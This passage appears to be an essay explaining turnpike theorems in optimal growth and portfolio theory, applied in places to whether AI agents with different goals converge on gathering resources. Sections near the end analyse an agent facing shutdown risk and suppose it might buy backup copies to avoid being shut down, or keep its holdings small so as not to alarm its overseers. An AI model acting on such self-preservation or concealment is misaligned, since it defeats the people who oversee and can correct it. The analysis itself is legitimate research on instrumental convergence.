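Ramsey thought it ethically indefensible to discount later generations' enjoyment. Groth (2017), in *Optimal capital accumulation*, reports the view in the Stern Review on climate change that the only acceptable reason for discounting is the small chance that humanity dies out, which justifies a rate well below 0.1% a year. A planner who discounts at that rate would hold at least 16.7 units. Koopmans found, in his contribution to the *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, that if the planner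 has no end date, zero is the smallest discount rate for which a best path exists. A negative rate would put the turnpike above the golden rule, and staying there for ever is wasteful.

Because $u'(c)$ cancels, the shape of the utility function does not affect the location of the turnpike. Two equally patient planners approach the same stock even if one thinks a second helping is worth nearly as much as the first and the other thinks it is worth very little. A discussant of Koopmans's paper in the *Study week* volume likewise observed that the rate of interest on the golden rule path does not depend on consumers' utility functions.

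This independence disappears when technology improves steadily. Groth shows that the right-hand side then gains a term of roughly $\theta g$, where $g$ is the rate of technical progress and $\theta$ measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At $\theta=1$, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of a further unit, and at $\theta=3$ it cuts that value to an eighth. With 2% progress and a 1% discount rate, the turnpike in the example is 8.5 units of capital per unit of effective labour (labour adjusted for better technology) when $\theta$ is 1, and 4.5 when it is 3. Later generations will be richer anyway, so a planner with a high $\theta$ has less reason to save for them.

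### Plans with an end date

A turnpike theorem in the original sense also assumes that the planner has a finite horizon and a required final stock. HET Website's *Optimal Growth* credits the one-good result to Samuelson (1965), whose *A catenary turnpike theorem involving consumption and the golden rule* treated the case without discounting, and Cass (1966), whose *Optimum Growth in an Aggregative Model of Capital Accumulation* established it for the modified golden rule. If the required final stock is small, the planner consumes much of the capital near the end of the horizon.

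The gap between the stock and the turnpike roughly follows a catenary, the curve of a hanging chain. Suppose utility is logarithmic ($\theta=1$), there is no discounting, and the stock has to start and finish 10% below the golden rule. Halfway through a 50-year plan it is still about 4.5% below. Halfway through a 100-year plan it is 1.1% below, and halfway through a 200-year plan less than 0.1%. The curve is symmetric because near the turnpike the planner approaches and leaves at the same rate, 5.8% of the remaining gap per year. Discounting makes the curve lopsided, and at a 5% discount rate the planner closes the gap by about 11% a year on the way in and widens it by about 16% a year on the way out.

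The shape of utility affects these speeds. Without discounting, a planner with $\theta=1$ halves the gap every 12 years, while one with $\theta=4$ takes 24 years because it dislikes large swings in consumption more. Shell (1968), in *Applications of Pontryagin's Maximum Principle to Economics*, proved that a planner with linear utility, for whom each unit of consumption counts the same however much people already consume, reaches the turnpike exactly. If this planner starts with too little capital, it saves everything until the stock reaches the turnpike level, holds it there, and leaves at the last moment that still allows it to meet the target. Shell found that the plan only comes close to the turnpike if utility is curved, or if separate industries for consumption and investment use capital in different proportions.

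### Value loss in units of utility

An economy with one good has no mix of goods to choose, so the one-good theorem leaves out much of the original question. In 1965, Atsumi gave the first rigorous proof for a running goal with more than one capital good, in a two-good economy with a growing population. Gale in 1967 and McKenzie in 1968 extended it to many goods. All three kept the structure of Radner's proof but measured the losses in utility.

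Gale and McKenzie described each period by a function $u(x,y)$, a form that the encyclopaedia article *Optimal Growth* still uses. It gives the highest utility people can get in a period that starts with stocks $x$ and ends with stocks $y$. The turnpike is the stock $k^*$ that gives the most utility when it is maintained unchanged. Write $u^*$ for that utility. If mixtures of feasible plans are also feasible and do at least as well as the average of their parts, there are prices $p$, in units of utility per unit of each good, such that

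$$u(x,y)+p(y-x)\le u^*$$

for every feasible period. A planner can therefore get more than $u^*$ in a period only by running down stocks of at least equal value. The difference between the two sides is the value loss of the period. Without discounting, adding up all $T$ periods gives

$$\text{total utility}=Tu^*-p(k_T-k_0)-\text{total value loss}.$$

The first two terms on the right are the same for every plan with the same horizon and the same initial and final stocks, so the best plan is the one with the smallest total value loss. As in Radner's proof, a comparison plan goes to the turnpike, stays there and leaves in time to meet the target. Its total loss $L$ does not depend on $T$, and the best plan loses at most $L$. If every period spent farther than $\varepsilon$ from the turnpike loses at least $m$, the best plan can contain at most $L/m$ such periods. This bound is independent of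 the horizon, as it is in Radner's proof, where losses multiply instead of adding.

In the one-good example with yearly periods, suppose each unit of consumption counts the same. The price of capital is then 1, and the value loss in any year is the difference between 1.72 and the consumption that the opening stock could sustain. A planner starts with 6.1 units and must finish with 6.1. The comparison plan saves nearly everything for seven years, holds 17.2 units, and consumes the surplus in the final year. Its total loss is 0.51, and the best plan can lose no more than that. A year that opens with 6.1 units or less loses at least 0.20, so the best plan has at most two such years, whether it runs for 50 years or 500. A year that opens with 13.1 units or less may lose as little as 0.019, so the same argument limits those years only to 26.

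Two difficulties carry over from the earlier theorem. Gale had to prove that the economy can reach the turnpike in a fixed number of periods, and McKenzie had to allow for a von Neumann facet. Discounting causes a new problem because it makes losses in the distant future count for very little, so their total may never exceed $L$. Under heavy discounting, plans may not converge at all.

### Comparing plans that never end

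If the planner has no end date and does not discount, almost every sensible plan has infinite total utility, so the planner can't rank them by their totals. Ramsey avoided this by adding up how far each year fell short of "bliss", a state in which people want nothing more or more capital would add nothing. Koopmans argued in the *Study week* volume that when the population grows steadily, the golden rule path can replace bliss, and that it is easier to imagine.

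Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed a more general method, the overtaking criterion, in the same journal issue in 1965. By this criterion, one plan is better than another if its running total of utility eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. Suppose the economy with 6.1 units of capital has no end date. One plan keeps the stock at 6.1 and consumes 1.52 every year. The other consumes almost nothing for seven years to build up 17.2 units, and then consumes 1.72 a year forever. The second plan is behind for 58 years, and few of the people who gave up consumption would live to see it move ahead. But it does so in the 59th year and never falls behind again, so it is better by this criterion.

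The criterion does not rank every pair of plans. If one plan yields 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and another yields 1, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, the plan with the higher running total changes every period. This matters less for turnpike theory because a plan that stays away from the turnpike for too many periods accumulates value losses without limit, so a plan that goes there and stays will overtake it.

### Different tastes, different turnpikes

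In all these theorems, the starting and final stocks affect only the two ends of a long plan. The planner's goal for consumption along the way also affects the middle. This effect depends on how patient the planner is and, when there are several goods, on which of them the planner wants to consume.

Suppose an economy produces wheat and sheep. People can eat wheat or sow it, and eat sheep or breed from them, so each good serves as its own capital. The two industries share one unit of labour. An industry with stock $k$ and labour $L$ produces $k^{1/3}L^{2/3}$, and each stock loses 5% every year. One planner's yearly utility is $0.9\ln(\text{wheat eaten})+0.1\ln(\text{sheep eaten})$, and another's has the weights reversed. Neither planner discounts future utility.

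Each industry follows the golden rule, with 17.2 units of capital per unit of labour. The planners divide labour in proportion to their tastes because both goods take equal resources to make. On the turnpike, the wheat lover holds 15.5 units of wheat and 1.7 of sheep, and the sheep lover holds the reverse. Technology and patience determine the total, which is 17.2 for both planners, and taste determines the mix. At a 5% discount rate, each planner would hold 5.5 units of the preferred good and 0.6 of the other.

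If the wheat lover had to start and finish with mostly sheep, she would still hold close to 15.5 units of wheat and 1.7 of sheep in the middle of a long plan. But a longer horizon does not bring the two planners' stocks closer together, and their wheat shares differ by 80 percentage points year after year. In the previous section, planners who wanted entirely different final stocks were within one point of each other five periods before the end. Similarly, in engineers' control problems, the cost function for each period determines the turnpike.

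Agents who value consumption in every period may hold different stocks for ever, and how much the stocks differ depends on the technology. If the same machines could make either product equally well, the planners would hold the same machines and differ only in what they consumed. The wheat and sheep planners also compete for labour, which they can't produce. In an economy where every input can be produced, most of the stock may be used to make more stock, whatever the planner likes to consume.

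Suppose that two planners run the two-good economy from the previous section, which can double every period. One consumes only good 1 and the other only good 2, both with logarithmic utility and no end date. At a discount factor of 0.95, each consumes 5% of the value of its stocks every period and reinvests the rest. Just before they consume, good 1 makes up 52% of the first planner's stocks and 48% of the second's. At a discount factor of 0.7, the shares are 61% and 37%. Greater patience therefore brings the two mixes closer together here, but it has no effect on the mix in the wheat and sheep economy.

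Running goals can even lead to the von Neumann path. If a unit of consumption counts the same however much the planner consumes in that period, and the discount factor is above 0.5, the planner does better to postpone nearly all consumption until close to the end, almost as if it had an end goal. This is because stocks in this economy double each period, while the value of consuming a unit falls by less than half.

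Bostrom's agent that calculates the digits of pi forever may need different resources early on depending on how it values those digits. If it cares only about how many digits it has by some distant date, it has an end goal and may build up general resources before calculating much. If it wants a steady supply of new digits, it has a running goal and needs suitable computers from early on and for as long as it runs. An agent with another running goal may need different equipment for just as long.

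## How patient must the agent be?

Koopmans proved that in an economy with one good, a planner with no end date moves steadily towards the modified golden rule stock at any positive discount rate. Greater impatience only lowers this turnpike. When capital goods and consumption goods need different methods of production, impatience can keep the planner from settling at any one stock. The best plan may swing between two stocks for ever, or follow a path so irregular that it looks random, although the planner has perfect foresight and nothing in the economy is random.

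### How discounting weakens the proof

Without discounting, the best plan is far from the turnpike in at most $L/m$ periods, where $L$ is the total value loss of the comparison plan and $m$ is the smallest possible value loss in such a period.

Now let $\beta$ be the discount factor. A loss that occurs $t$ periods ahead counts for only $\beta^t$ of its size, so a plan that loses $m$ in every period for ever has a total loss of

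$$m+\beta m+\beta^2m+\dots=\frac{m}{1-\beta}.$$

This total is finite. If it is smaller than $L$, the loss from moving to the turnpike, the planner may do better to stay away for ever.

Suppose that $L$ is 10 and $m$ is 0.2. Without discounting, the best plan spends at most 50 periods far from the turnpike. At a discount factor of 0.95, the losses from staying away forever may total only 4, so the proof doesn't rule that out. At 0.99, they total at least 20 and pass 10 by the 69th period, so the plan must come near the turnpike by then. The threshold in this example is a discount factor of 0.98, but it varies between economies because it depends on $L$ and $m$.

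A plan that comes near the turnpike might leave again. In 1976, José Scheinkman ruled this out for the best path when the utility function is smooth and the discount factor is close enough to 1. He showed first that the best path visits a small neighbourhood of the turnpike at least once, and then that, if the neighbourhood is small enough, the path stays there and converges to the turnpike. David Cass and Karl Shell published a similar theorem in the same year.

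McKenzie's version, from 1983, allows for a von Neumann facet. He compared the stocks $k_t$ and prices $q_t$ on the best path with the stocks $k$ and prices $q$ on the turnpike, and followed the quantity

$$G_t=-(q_t-q)(k_t-k).$$

$G_t$ is never negative, because a planner who holds more of a good than the turnpike requires tends to value a further unit of it less. From one period to the next, it satisfies

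$$G_{t+1}\le\frac{G_t}{\beta}-m$$

as long as the path is far from the facet. Discounting lets $G_t$ grow, as interest makes a debt grow, while the value loss pulls it down. If the planner is patient enough, the value loss is larger than the interest, and $G_t$ would eventually fall below zero if the path never came near the facet. Since that is impossible, the path has to come near.

Under McKenzie's neighbourhood theorem, the path eventually stays within some distance of the turnpike, provided that plans on the facet itself approach the turnpike. Inside this neighbourhood, the path may still cycle or move irregularly. The theorem covers less patient planners if we accept a larger neighbourhood. With stronger assumptions about the curvature of utility, the path converges to the turnpike itself if the planner is patient enough.

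Some economies with many goods converge to a steady state however impatient the agent is. One example is a firm whose profit in each period is a part that depends on its capital plus a part that depends on how much it changes that capital. If such a firm has only one best steady state, it converges there at any discount factor.

### Why an impatient planner might cycle

Suppose that workers can either bake bread, which takes many machines per worker, or build machines, which takes few. Machines last for one period. When machines are plentiful, the planner sends most workers to the bakeries, so few machines are built for the next period. Then the bakeries can employ few people, so the others build machines, and the cycle starts again. In 1985, Jess Benhabib and Kazuo Nishimura identified the general condition for such cycles, which is that a larger stock today must make it less attractive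 to leave a large stock for tomorrow.

A planner who does not discount the future would not cycle forever, because a steady stock halfway between the two extremes yields at least as much utility per period as the cycle averages. But to reach that stock from a period of plenty, the planner has to take workers out of the bakeries now and wait for the benefit. An impatient planner may decide this is not worthwhile.

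### Any rule can be optimal

A planner with no end date follows a rule that gives next period's capital stock for every stock held today. Boldrin and Montrucchio (1986), in *On the indeterminacy of capital accumulation paths*, proved that any twice-differentiable rule is optimal in some standard growth model with a low enough discount factor. Economists call this an "anything goes" theorem. Deneckere and Pelikan's *Competitive chaos* (1986) gave examples of economies with stable cycles of every length and of others with chaotic paths.

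A well-known chaotic rule is the logistic map,

$$h(x)=4x(1-x),$$

where the stock $x$ lies between 0 and 1. Small differences grow quickly under this rule. Two planners who start with 0.300 and 0.301 units hold 0.45 and 0.72 units eight periods later, although they have the same goal and the same technology.

To find a model in which this rule is optimal, we can work backwards. Normally an economist starts with a utility function and calculates the value of each stock, meaning the total discounted utility that the best plan can get from it. Here we choose the value first, for instance

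$$V(x)=40x-5x^2.$$

More stock is always worth having, but each extra unit is worth a little less. We then choose the utility of a period that starts with $x$ and ends with $y$ so that this value comes out right. At a discount factor of 0.03, we can take

$$u(x,y)=V(x)-0.03\,V(y)-\tfrac12\,(y-h(x))^2.$$

The planner chooses $y$ to maximise this period's utility plus the discounted value of what is left, $u(x,y)+0.03\,V(y)$. The two terms in $V(y)$ cancel, leaving $V(x)-\tfrac12(y-h(x))^2$. This is largest when $y=h(x)$, so the chaotic rule is optimal and the planner gets $V(x)$.

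This trick would work for any rule and any discount factor if utility could have any shape. In a standard growth model, utility must rise with the starting stock, fall as the planner leaves more for later, and be concave, meaning that a mix of two plans gives at least the average of their utilities. The function above meets all three conditions. The discount factor matters for concavity because $V$ curves downwards, so subtracting $0.03\,V(y)$ bends utility slightly upwards in $y$. If we replace 0.03 with anything above about 0.038, this bend is too strong for the function to remain concave.

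Boldrin and Montrucchio's construction is a more general form of this one. Kaushik Mitra's *On capital accumulation paths in a neoclassical stochastic growth model* (1998) extends it to economies with random shocks and restates their estimate of how low the discount factor has to be. The estimate depends on how steep and how curved the rule is. For the logistic map it is 0.011, which means a planner would give next period's utility about one-ninetieth the weight of this period's. A discount factor this low is sufficient but not necessary, as the example with 0.03 shows.

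### The exact limits

Patient planners can't follow very erratic rules. To see why, suppose two planners start with different stocks, and a third starts halfway between them and follows the average of their plans. Because utility is concave, the third planner does at least as well as the average of the other two. Call its gain over that average the benefit from averaging. The third planner can always get next period's benefit by continuing to average, so today's benefit is at least $\beta$ times next period's. For a smooth value function, the benefit is roughly proportional to the square of the distance between the two stocks, so in the long run the distance between two nearby paths can't grow by more than a factor of $1/\sqrt\beta$ per period on average.

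For the logistic map, this argument limits $\beta$ to at most 1/16, or 0.0625, because the map multiplies distances near a stock of zero by 4, so $1/\sqrt\beta$ must be at least 4. An earlier proof of the general inequality did not cover this case, because zero lies on the edge of the range of possible stocks. Sorger (2008) closed that gap in *Some notes on discount factor restrictions for dynamic optimization problems*. He also cites a result in the other direction, from his work with Tapan Mitra, that a rule that never stretches distances by more than a factor $s$ is optimal in some model at every discount factor up to $1/s^2$. For the logistic map, both results give 1/16.

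Economists have studied cycles of three periods in particular, because a rule that allows one also allows chaotic paths. In *Period Three Implies Heavy Discounting* (1994), Sorger showed that such a cycle can't be optimal in a model with one capital good unless the discount rate exceeds 82% per period, which means a discount factor below about 0.55. Nishimura and co-authors had examples at around 0.36. Tapan Mitra and, independently, Nishimura and Yano (1996), in *On the least upper bound of discount factors*, closed the gap by finding the exact limit:

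$$\left(\frac{\sqrt5-1}{2}\right)^2\approx0.382.$$

The 0.382 bound comes from the golden ratio, about 1.618. Suppose the cycle runs from a low stock to a middle one, then to a high one and back to the low one. If the rule is continuous, the stocks between low and middle lead to the whole range between middle and high, and the stocks between middle and high lead to the whole range from low to high. The number of clearly different paths then grows at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, and so on, where the ratio of each number to the one before approaches 1.618. Sorger's 2008 paper shows that, if the value function is smooth, the number of paths can't grow by more than a factor of $1/\sqrt\beta$ per period. So $1/\sqrt\beta$ must be at least 1.618, which means $\beta$ is at most $1/1.618^2$, or about 0.382.

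Whether these limits are extreme depends on how long a period lasts. A planner who discounts at 4% a year has a discount factor of 0.375 over 25 years, just low enough to allow a three-period cycle, which would take 75 years. If a period lasts one year, the same cycle requires a discount rate of more than 160% a year. The logistic map requires a discount rate of at least 12% a year with 25-year periods and 1,500% with one-year periods. In these models a period is the time from one decision about the stock to the next, so an agent that can rebuild its stock every week is very patient per period even if it discounts at 4% a year.

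A low discount factor allows these paths but does not guarantee them. *Exact parametric restrictions for 3-cycles in the RSS model* (Deng, Khan and Mitra, 2020) derives the conditions for three-period cycles in one two-sector economy, which also depend on the productivity of labour and on how fast capital wears out.

### Choosing the economy first or the patience first

The convergence theorems are compatible with the "anything goes" theorem because they put their conditions in a different order. Scheinkman, Cass and Shell start with an economy that meets their assumptions and show that the best path converges if the agent is patient enough, where the patience required can depend on the economy. Boldrin and Montrucchio start with a rule and look for an economy and a discount factor that make it optimal.

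For any discount factor below 1, there is an economy with no convergence, so no single level of patience is enough for all economies. Consider the rule $h(x)=1-x$, under which a planner who holds 0.9 units today holds 0.1 next period, then 0.9 again, and so on. This rule never increases the distance between two stocks, so by the result that Sorger cites, it is optimal in some economy even at a discount factor of 0.999. In that economy, a steady stock is only very slightly better than the swings, and even a discount rate of 0.1% is enough to make switching to it not worthwhile. With the same utility function and a still more patient planner, the stock would converge.

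Chaos is possible at low discount rates too, as Nishimura, Sorger and Makoto Yano proved in 1994. For example, if this period's stock is $x$, it can be optimal at a discount factor of 0.95 for next period's stock to be 1.025 times $x$ or $1-x$, whichever is smaller. The path never settles down, but after a while it stays between 0.4997 and 0.5125, so an observer who measures stocks to the nearest 5% would see a turnpike. At this discount factor, if there is one capital good and the value function is smooth, small differences between paths take at least 27 periods on average to double, whereas under the logistic map they typically double every period.

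The order of the conditions matters for instrumental convergence. The utility function $u(x,y)$ combines the technology with the agent's running goal, so "some economy" can also mean "some goal". The claim that agents with almost any goal share a path fixes the agents' patience first and then lets their goals vary. The turnpike theorems don't support this claim unless something limits the range of goals. They don't refute it either, because the counterexamples show that exceptions exist but not how common they are.

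### Risk of loss as discounting

An agent that cares about the future as much as the present may still act as if it discounted the future. Suppose that in each period someone shuts the agent down for good with probability $h$, after which it gains nothing. The agent survives to collect a reward planned for $t$ periods ahead with probability $(1-h)^t$. An agent with a discount factor of $\beta$ that faces this risk therefore makes the same choices as an agent with a discount factor of $\beta(1-h)$ that faces no risk of shutdown.

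Theft has the same effect if the thief takes everything and the agent starts again from a fixed small stock. The agent's prospects after the theft then don't depend on how much it had saved, so they give it no reason to save more. In the one-good example from the previous section, a 4.8% chance per year of losing everything is equivalent to a discount rate of 5%, and lowers the turnpike from 17.2 units to 6.1. If a thief instead takes the same share of the stock every year, the loss works like faster wear.

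The equivalence depends on the risk being constant. If the agent can lower the risk by spending some of its stock on guards or backup copies, a high risk may be a reason to gather more. If a large stock attracts thieves or alarms the people who can shut the agent down, the agent has another reason to keep its stock small.

### What short-sighted agents do

The theorems no longer guarantee that an impatient agent will follow a path it shares with others, but this doesn't imply that impatient agents gather no resources. The planner who follows the logistic map would always accept a free addition to its stock, since each extra unit raises its total utility by at least 30. Planners in every model that Boldrin and Montrucchio's theorem provides would also accept one, because utility in these models always rises with the starting stock.

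An impatient agent may gather very little. In the one-good economy, a planner with a discount factor of 0.375 per year still has a turnpike, but it is only 0.09 units, about half a percent of the golden rule stock. If production has increasing returns at low levels, so that a small factory is much less efficient than a large one, a sufficiently impatient planner runs the stock down to nothing. A moderately impatient planner does so only if it starts below some critical stock, and otherwise builds up towards a higher steady state. Two agents with the same goal and patience can therefore end up with different stocks because one started with slightly more.

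When agents with different degrees of patience trade, the most patient ones tend to end up with the capital. Ramsey conjectured this in 1928, and Robert Becker confirmed it in 1980 in a model with many households, where the most patient households own all the capital in the long run. Agents patient enough for a turnpike theorem to apply could therefore own nearly all the capital in such an economy, even if most agents were too impatient for one.

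## Do investors with different tastes for risk converge on one portfolio?

Apart from the chance of shutdown or theft, growth in the models so far has been certain. Under certainty, a planner who maximizes the number of ships makes the same choices as one who maximizes its square root, and Radner's theorem gives the same result for both. Under risk, their choices can differ. Suppose one plan yields exactly 81 ships, and another yields 200 ships or none with equal chances. The first planner prefers the gamble because it yields 100 ships on average, while the second prefers the safe plan because the square root is 9, compared with an average of about 7.1 for the gamble.

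Economists have studied this difference mostly for investors who divide their money between safe and risky assets. Portfolio turnpike theorems show that some differences in taste for risk stop mattering over a long horizon, while others matter however long the horizon is.

### A number for the taste for risk

Let $U(x)$ be an investor's utility from ending with wealth $x$, so that the slope $U'(x)$ is the value of one more dollar. Relative risk aversion measures how fast this value falls as the investor gets richer:

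$$\gamma=-\frac{x\,U''(x)}{U'(x)}.$$

Applying the same formula to consumption instead of wealth gives the $\theta$ of the one-good economy. For most utility functions, $\gamma$ varies with wealth. It is constant only for power utility, $x^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$, and for log utility, $\ln x$, which replaces the power formula when $\gamma=1$.

An investor with power utility keeps a constant share of wealth in the risky asset, called the Merton portfolio after the economist Robert Merton. If the risky asset returns $m$ more than the safe rate on average and has a volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly return) of $\sigma$, this share is

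$$w=\frac{m}{\gamma\sigma^2}.$$

Wealth then grows in the long run at $wm-\tfrac12w^2\sigma^2$ above the safe rate. The second term is subtracted because fluctuations slow compound growth. For example, after a 50% loss, the investor needs a 100% gain to recover. The table uses an excess return of 5% and a volatility of 20%. The last three columns show wealth after 100 years as a multiple of what the safe asset alone would have paid.

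| Relative risk aversion | Risky share | Growth above the safe rate | Average | Median | Exceeded in 99 cases out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ (square root) | 250% | 0% | 268,000 | 1 | 0.00001 |
| 1 (log) | 125% | 3.1% | 520 | 23 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 62.5% | 2.3% | 23 | 10 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 25% | 1.1% | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.96 |

An investor whose share is above 100% borrows to buy more of the risky asset. The formula for $w$ does not include the horizon, so investors with different power utilities hold different portfolios however long they plan to invest.

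### Why only high wealth matters

The portfolio turnpike theorem is about investors whose risk aversion changes with wealth but approaches some value $\gamma$ as they get very rich. The longer such an investor's horizon, the closer their current portfolio is to that of a power-utility investor with the same $\gamma$.

Suppose an investor has 100 now, must have at least 80 at the end, and has power utility with $\gamma=2$ over whatever is left above 80. Her relative risk aversion is 10 at a wealth of 100 but only 2.2 at a wealth of 1,000. Her best plan is to buy bonds that will pay 80 on the final date and put 62.5% of the remaining money into the risky asset. At a safe rate of 2%, the bonds cost 65.5 if the final date is 10 years away, so the risky asset makes up only 22% of her wealth. With 100 years to go, the bonds cost 10.8 and the risky share is 56%. With 200 years to go, the risky share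 is 62%. An otherwise identical investor who needs only 20 at the end starts with a higher risky share, but the gap between them shrinks from 31 percentage points with 10 years to go to 5 points with 100 years and less than 1 point with 200.

The same reasoning works for other utility functions. Huang and Zariphopoulou (1999), in *Turnpike behavior of long-term investments*, credit John Cox and Chi-fu Huang (1992) with the clearest account of it. If the interest rate is positive, a capped payoff far enough in the future costs almost nothing today. The investor therefore spends nearly all the money on uncapped payoffs, and chooses among them based on how much extra dollars are worth to the investor at very high wealth.

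The argument fails if the interest rate is zero, because the investor who needs 80 at the end must set aside 80 however long the horizon is, and her risky share stays at 12.5%.

The theorem concerns the portfolio at the start of a long horizon, so it resembles McKenzie's early turnpike. If the investor still has only 100 when 10 years remain, her risky share is back down to 22%. But most investors with long horizons will be much richer by then. *Abstract, classic, and explicit turnpikes* (Guasoni, Kardaras and colleagues, 2013) proves that, for investors who resemble the log investor at high wealth, convergence holds over the whole horizon with a probability that approaches 1 as the horizon grows. In most outcomes, these investors have no closing phase, because they end up too rich for their different tastes for risk at low wealth to matter.

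### Which investors and which markets

Jan Mossin proved the first portfolio turnpike in 1968. He assumed that $-U'(x)/U''(x)$ is a straight line, $ax+b$, as it is for the investor who needs 80 at the end. He thought the result probably held for other utility functions too, but could not prove it and called the question a promising area for future research. Hayne Leland extended the result in 1972 and named it the "portfolio turnpike". Stephen Ross and Nils Hakansson followed in 1974. Hakansson required the utility function to lie between two copies of a power function, one shifted a fixed distance to the left and the other to the right.

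Huberman and Ross (1983), in *Portfolio Turnpike Theorems, Risk Aversion, and Regularly Varying Utility Functions*, came closest to an exact condition. They showed that the best portfolio converges as the horizon grows only if relative risk aversion converges as wealth rises. The converse holds under further assumptions. An investor whose relative risk aversion swung between 2 and 5 with every tenfold increase in wealth would therefore never settle on a portfolio. Cox and Huang proved a version for continuous trading. Huang and Zariphopoulou then showed that it is enough for $U'(x)$ to become proportional to $x^{-\gamma}$ at high wealth. None of the conditions, including the earlier ones, covers all the others.

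The early proofs also assumed that returns are independent, so that a good year does not change the odds for the next one. *Portfolio turnpikes* (Dybvig, Rogers and Back, 1999) dropped this assumption for complete markets, where investors can insure against every source of risk. Guasoni and his co-authors needed neither independence nor complete markets. They mainly require that the safe asset grows without limit, that nobody can make a riskless profit from nothing, and that the investor's expected utility is finite.

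The last requirement can fail for bold investors. In one example, the expected return on the risky asset varies over time, and investors can profit by timing their purchases. If the shocks to the expected return are unrelated to the shocks to the price, the theorem holds for investors with $\gamma$ above ½. For those with $\gamma$ below ½, expected utility becomes infinite within a finite number of years, so there is no best portfolio to converge to.

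### How long it takes

*Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment Model* (Bian and Zheng, 2014) first estimated how fast the portfolios converge, for a market with constant interest rates and volatility. *Convergence Rates of Turnpike Theorems for Portfolio Choice in Stochastic Factor Models* (Yamamichi, 2025) extended the estimate to markets where these vary. The speed depends on how fast the utility function approaches a power function as wealth grows, and on how fast a bond that pays 1 at the end falls in price as the horizon lengthens. For the investor who needs 80 at the end, the gap between her risky share and 62.5% is exactly proportional to this price. At a safe rate of 2%, the gap halves for every 35 years added.

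Someone saving for a retirement 35 years away would therefore still be far from the turnpike. Dybvig and his co-authors criticized the whole literature, including their own theorems, because convergence often takes too long to be relevant.

They also found no convergence when investors withdraw money for consumption along the way. Guaranteeing a minimum amount of spending next year takes almost that full amount today, so the investor's attitude to risk at ordinary levels of wealth continues to matter. *Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment and Consumption Model* (2018) covers investors who value both consumption and final wealth. As the horizon grows, the risky share approaches a constant in some cases and a limit that still depends on the investor's wealth in others. Running goals, such as consumption along the way, therefore make convergence harder here, as they did in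 the economy with wheat and sheep.

### What happens when investors pool their money

Retirement funds often manage the savings of many people as a single portfolio. Suppose a fund has members with a risk aversion of 2 and members with a risk aversion of 5, and its manager maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities. If an extra dollar at today's wealth adds the same amount to each group's part of the sum, the fund has a risk aversion of 3.5. This falls to 2.3 if wealth doubles and to 2.003 if wealth grows tenfold. At high wealth, the cautious members place almost no value on further gains, so the fund's choices depend almost entirely on the bolder members' utility.

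By the turnpike theorem, a fund with a distant final date therefore invests for its least risk-averse members from the start. Guasoni and his co-authors point out that this is true whatever positive weights the manager gives to the members, and that most members will find the fund too risky. Yamamichi calculated how fast the fund's portfolio approaches the one its least risk-averse members would choose for themselves as the horizon lengthens. At a safe rate of 2%, the gap shrinks by about 2% for each year added to the horizon if every member receives a fixed proportion of the final wealth, and by about 1.2% if the manager also divides the final wealth to maximise the weighted sum.

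Guasoni, Muhle-Karbe and Xing (2013) report in *Robust Portfolios and Weak Incentives in Long Run Investments* that incentives for fund managers weaken as the horizon lengthens. A bonus that changes a manager's pay only at moderate levels of wealth has little effect on a portfolio chosen with very high wealth in mind.

### The portfolio that grows fastest

The log investor holds the fastest-growing portfolio in the table. If growth alone determined the turnpike, as it does on the von Neumann path, this portfolio would be the turnpike for every investor.

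The case for it began with a gambling problem. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives tips over a noisy telegraph line. Suppose the bets are on coin tosses at even odds, and the tips are right 60% of the time. The gambler has the highest expected wealth by betting everything each time, but will have nothing left after ten bets unless all ten succeed, which has a probability of 0.6%. If the gambler instead bets a fraction $f$ of the current wealth each time, wealth grows in the long run at a rate per bet of

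$$0.6\ln(1+f)+0.4\ln(1-f).$$

The growth rate is highest at $f=0.2$, where it is 2% per bet, so the gambler's money doubles about every 34 bets. Kelly showed that the maximum growth rate equals the rate at which the line transmits information, here 0.029 bits per toss.

The expression is also the expected logarithm of the factor by which wealth changes in one bet. The logarithm of final wealth is the sum of the logarithms for each bet, and by the law of large numbers their average approaches the expected value. So with probability 1, a strategy with a higher expected logarithm will eventually move ahead of one with a lower expected logarithm and stay ahead. In 1961, the statistician Leo Breiman proved that the strategy with the highest expected logarithm is best in the long run, both in the number of bets it takes to reach a distant target and in the size of the fortune after a large fixed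 number of bets.

The log investor may take a long time to get ahead reliably. With the returns in the table, the log investor has a 63% chance of being ahead of the investor with a risk aversion of 2 after 30 years, and this chance takes about 690 years to reach 95%. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* likewise found that the log strategy can take a very long time to dominate in risky ventures, although it can do so in a moderate number of rounds when risk is low.

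### Samuelson's objection

Samuelson accepted these theorems but denied that they give everyone a reason to use the Kelly strategy. *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (2011), a reprint of his 1979 paper in words of one syllable, opens by conceding that the log investor will almost surely "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk". He argued that a strategy that is almost sure to win may not have the highest expected utility, because it can lose a great deal in the rare cases when it loses.

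For the investor with a risk aversion of 2, the log portfolio is worth exactly as much as the safe asset alone. Its median result after 100 years is 23 times the safe asset's, but for her the bad outcomes cancel that advantage. Her own portfolio is worth as much to her as a safe asset that pays 1.6 percentage points more each year. She would give up 14% of her wealth to avoid switching to the log portfolio for 10 years, and 79% to avoid it for 100 years. The harm from following someone else's portfolio therefore grows with the horizon, whereas in a turnpike theorem the loss from following the turnpike at the wrong time is a fixed share.

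In letters to the finance professor William Ziemba, Samuelson illustrated this with three investors, Tom, Dick and Harriet, whose risk aversions are ½, 1 and 2. They can buy an asset that turns each dollar into either 4 dollars or 25 cents with equal chances. Tom invests everything in it, Dick half of his wealth and Harriet two ninths, and they keep to these shares however many rounds remain. Dick will almost surely end up ahead of the other two, but neither of them would want to switch to his strategy.

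Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, agrees that the objections are correct in theory and adds an example. In each of 1,000 simulations, a gambler started with $1,000 and made 700 bets that returned an average of $1.14 per dollar staked. With Kelly's rule, the median final result was $17,269 and the worst was $18. Halving the stakes lowered the median to $8,043 but raised the worst result to $145. Ziemba still defends the rule for long series of favourable bets, often with stakes reduced in this way.

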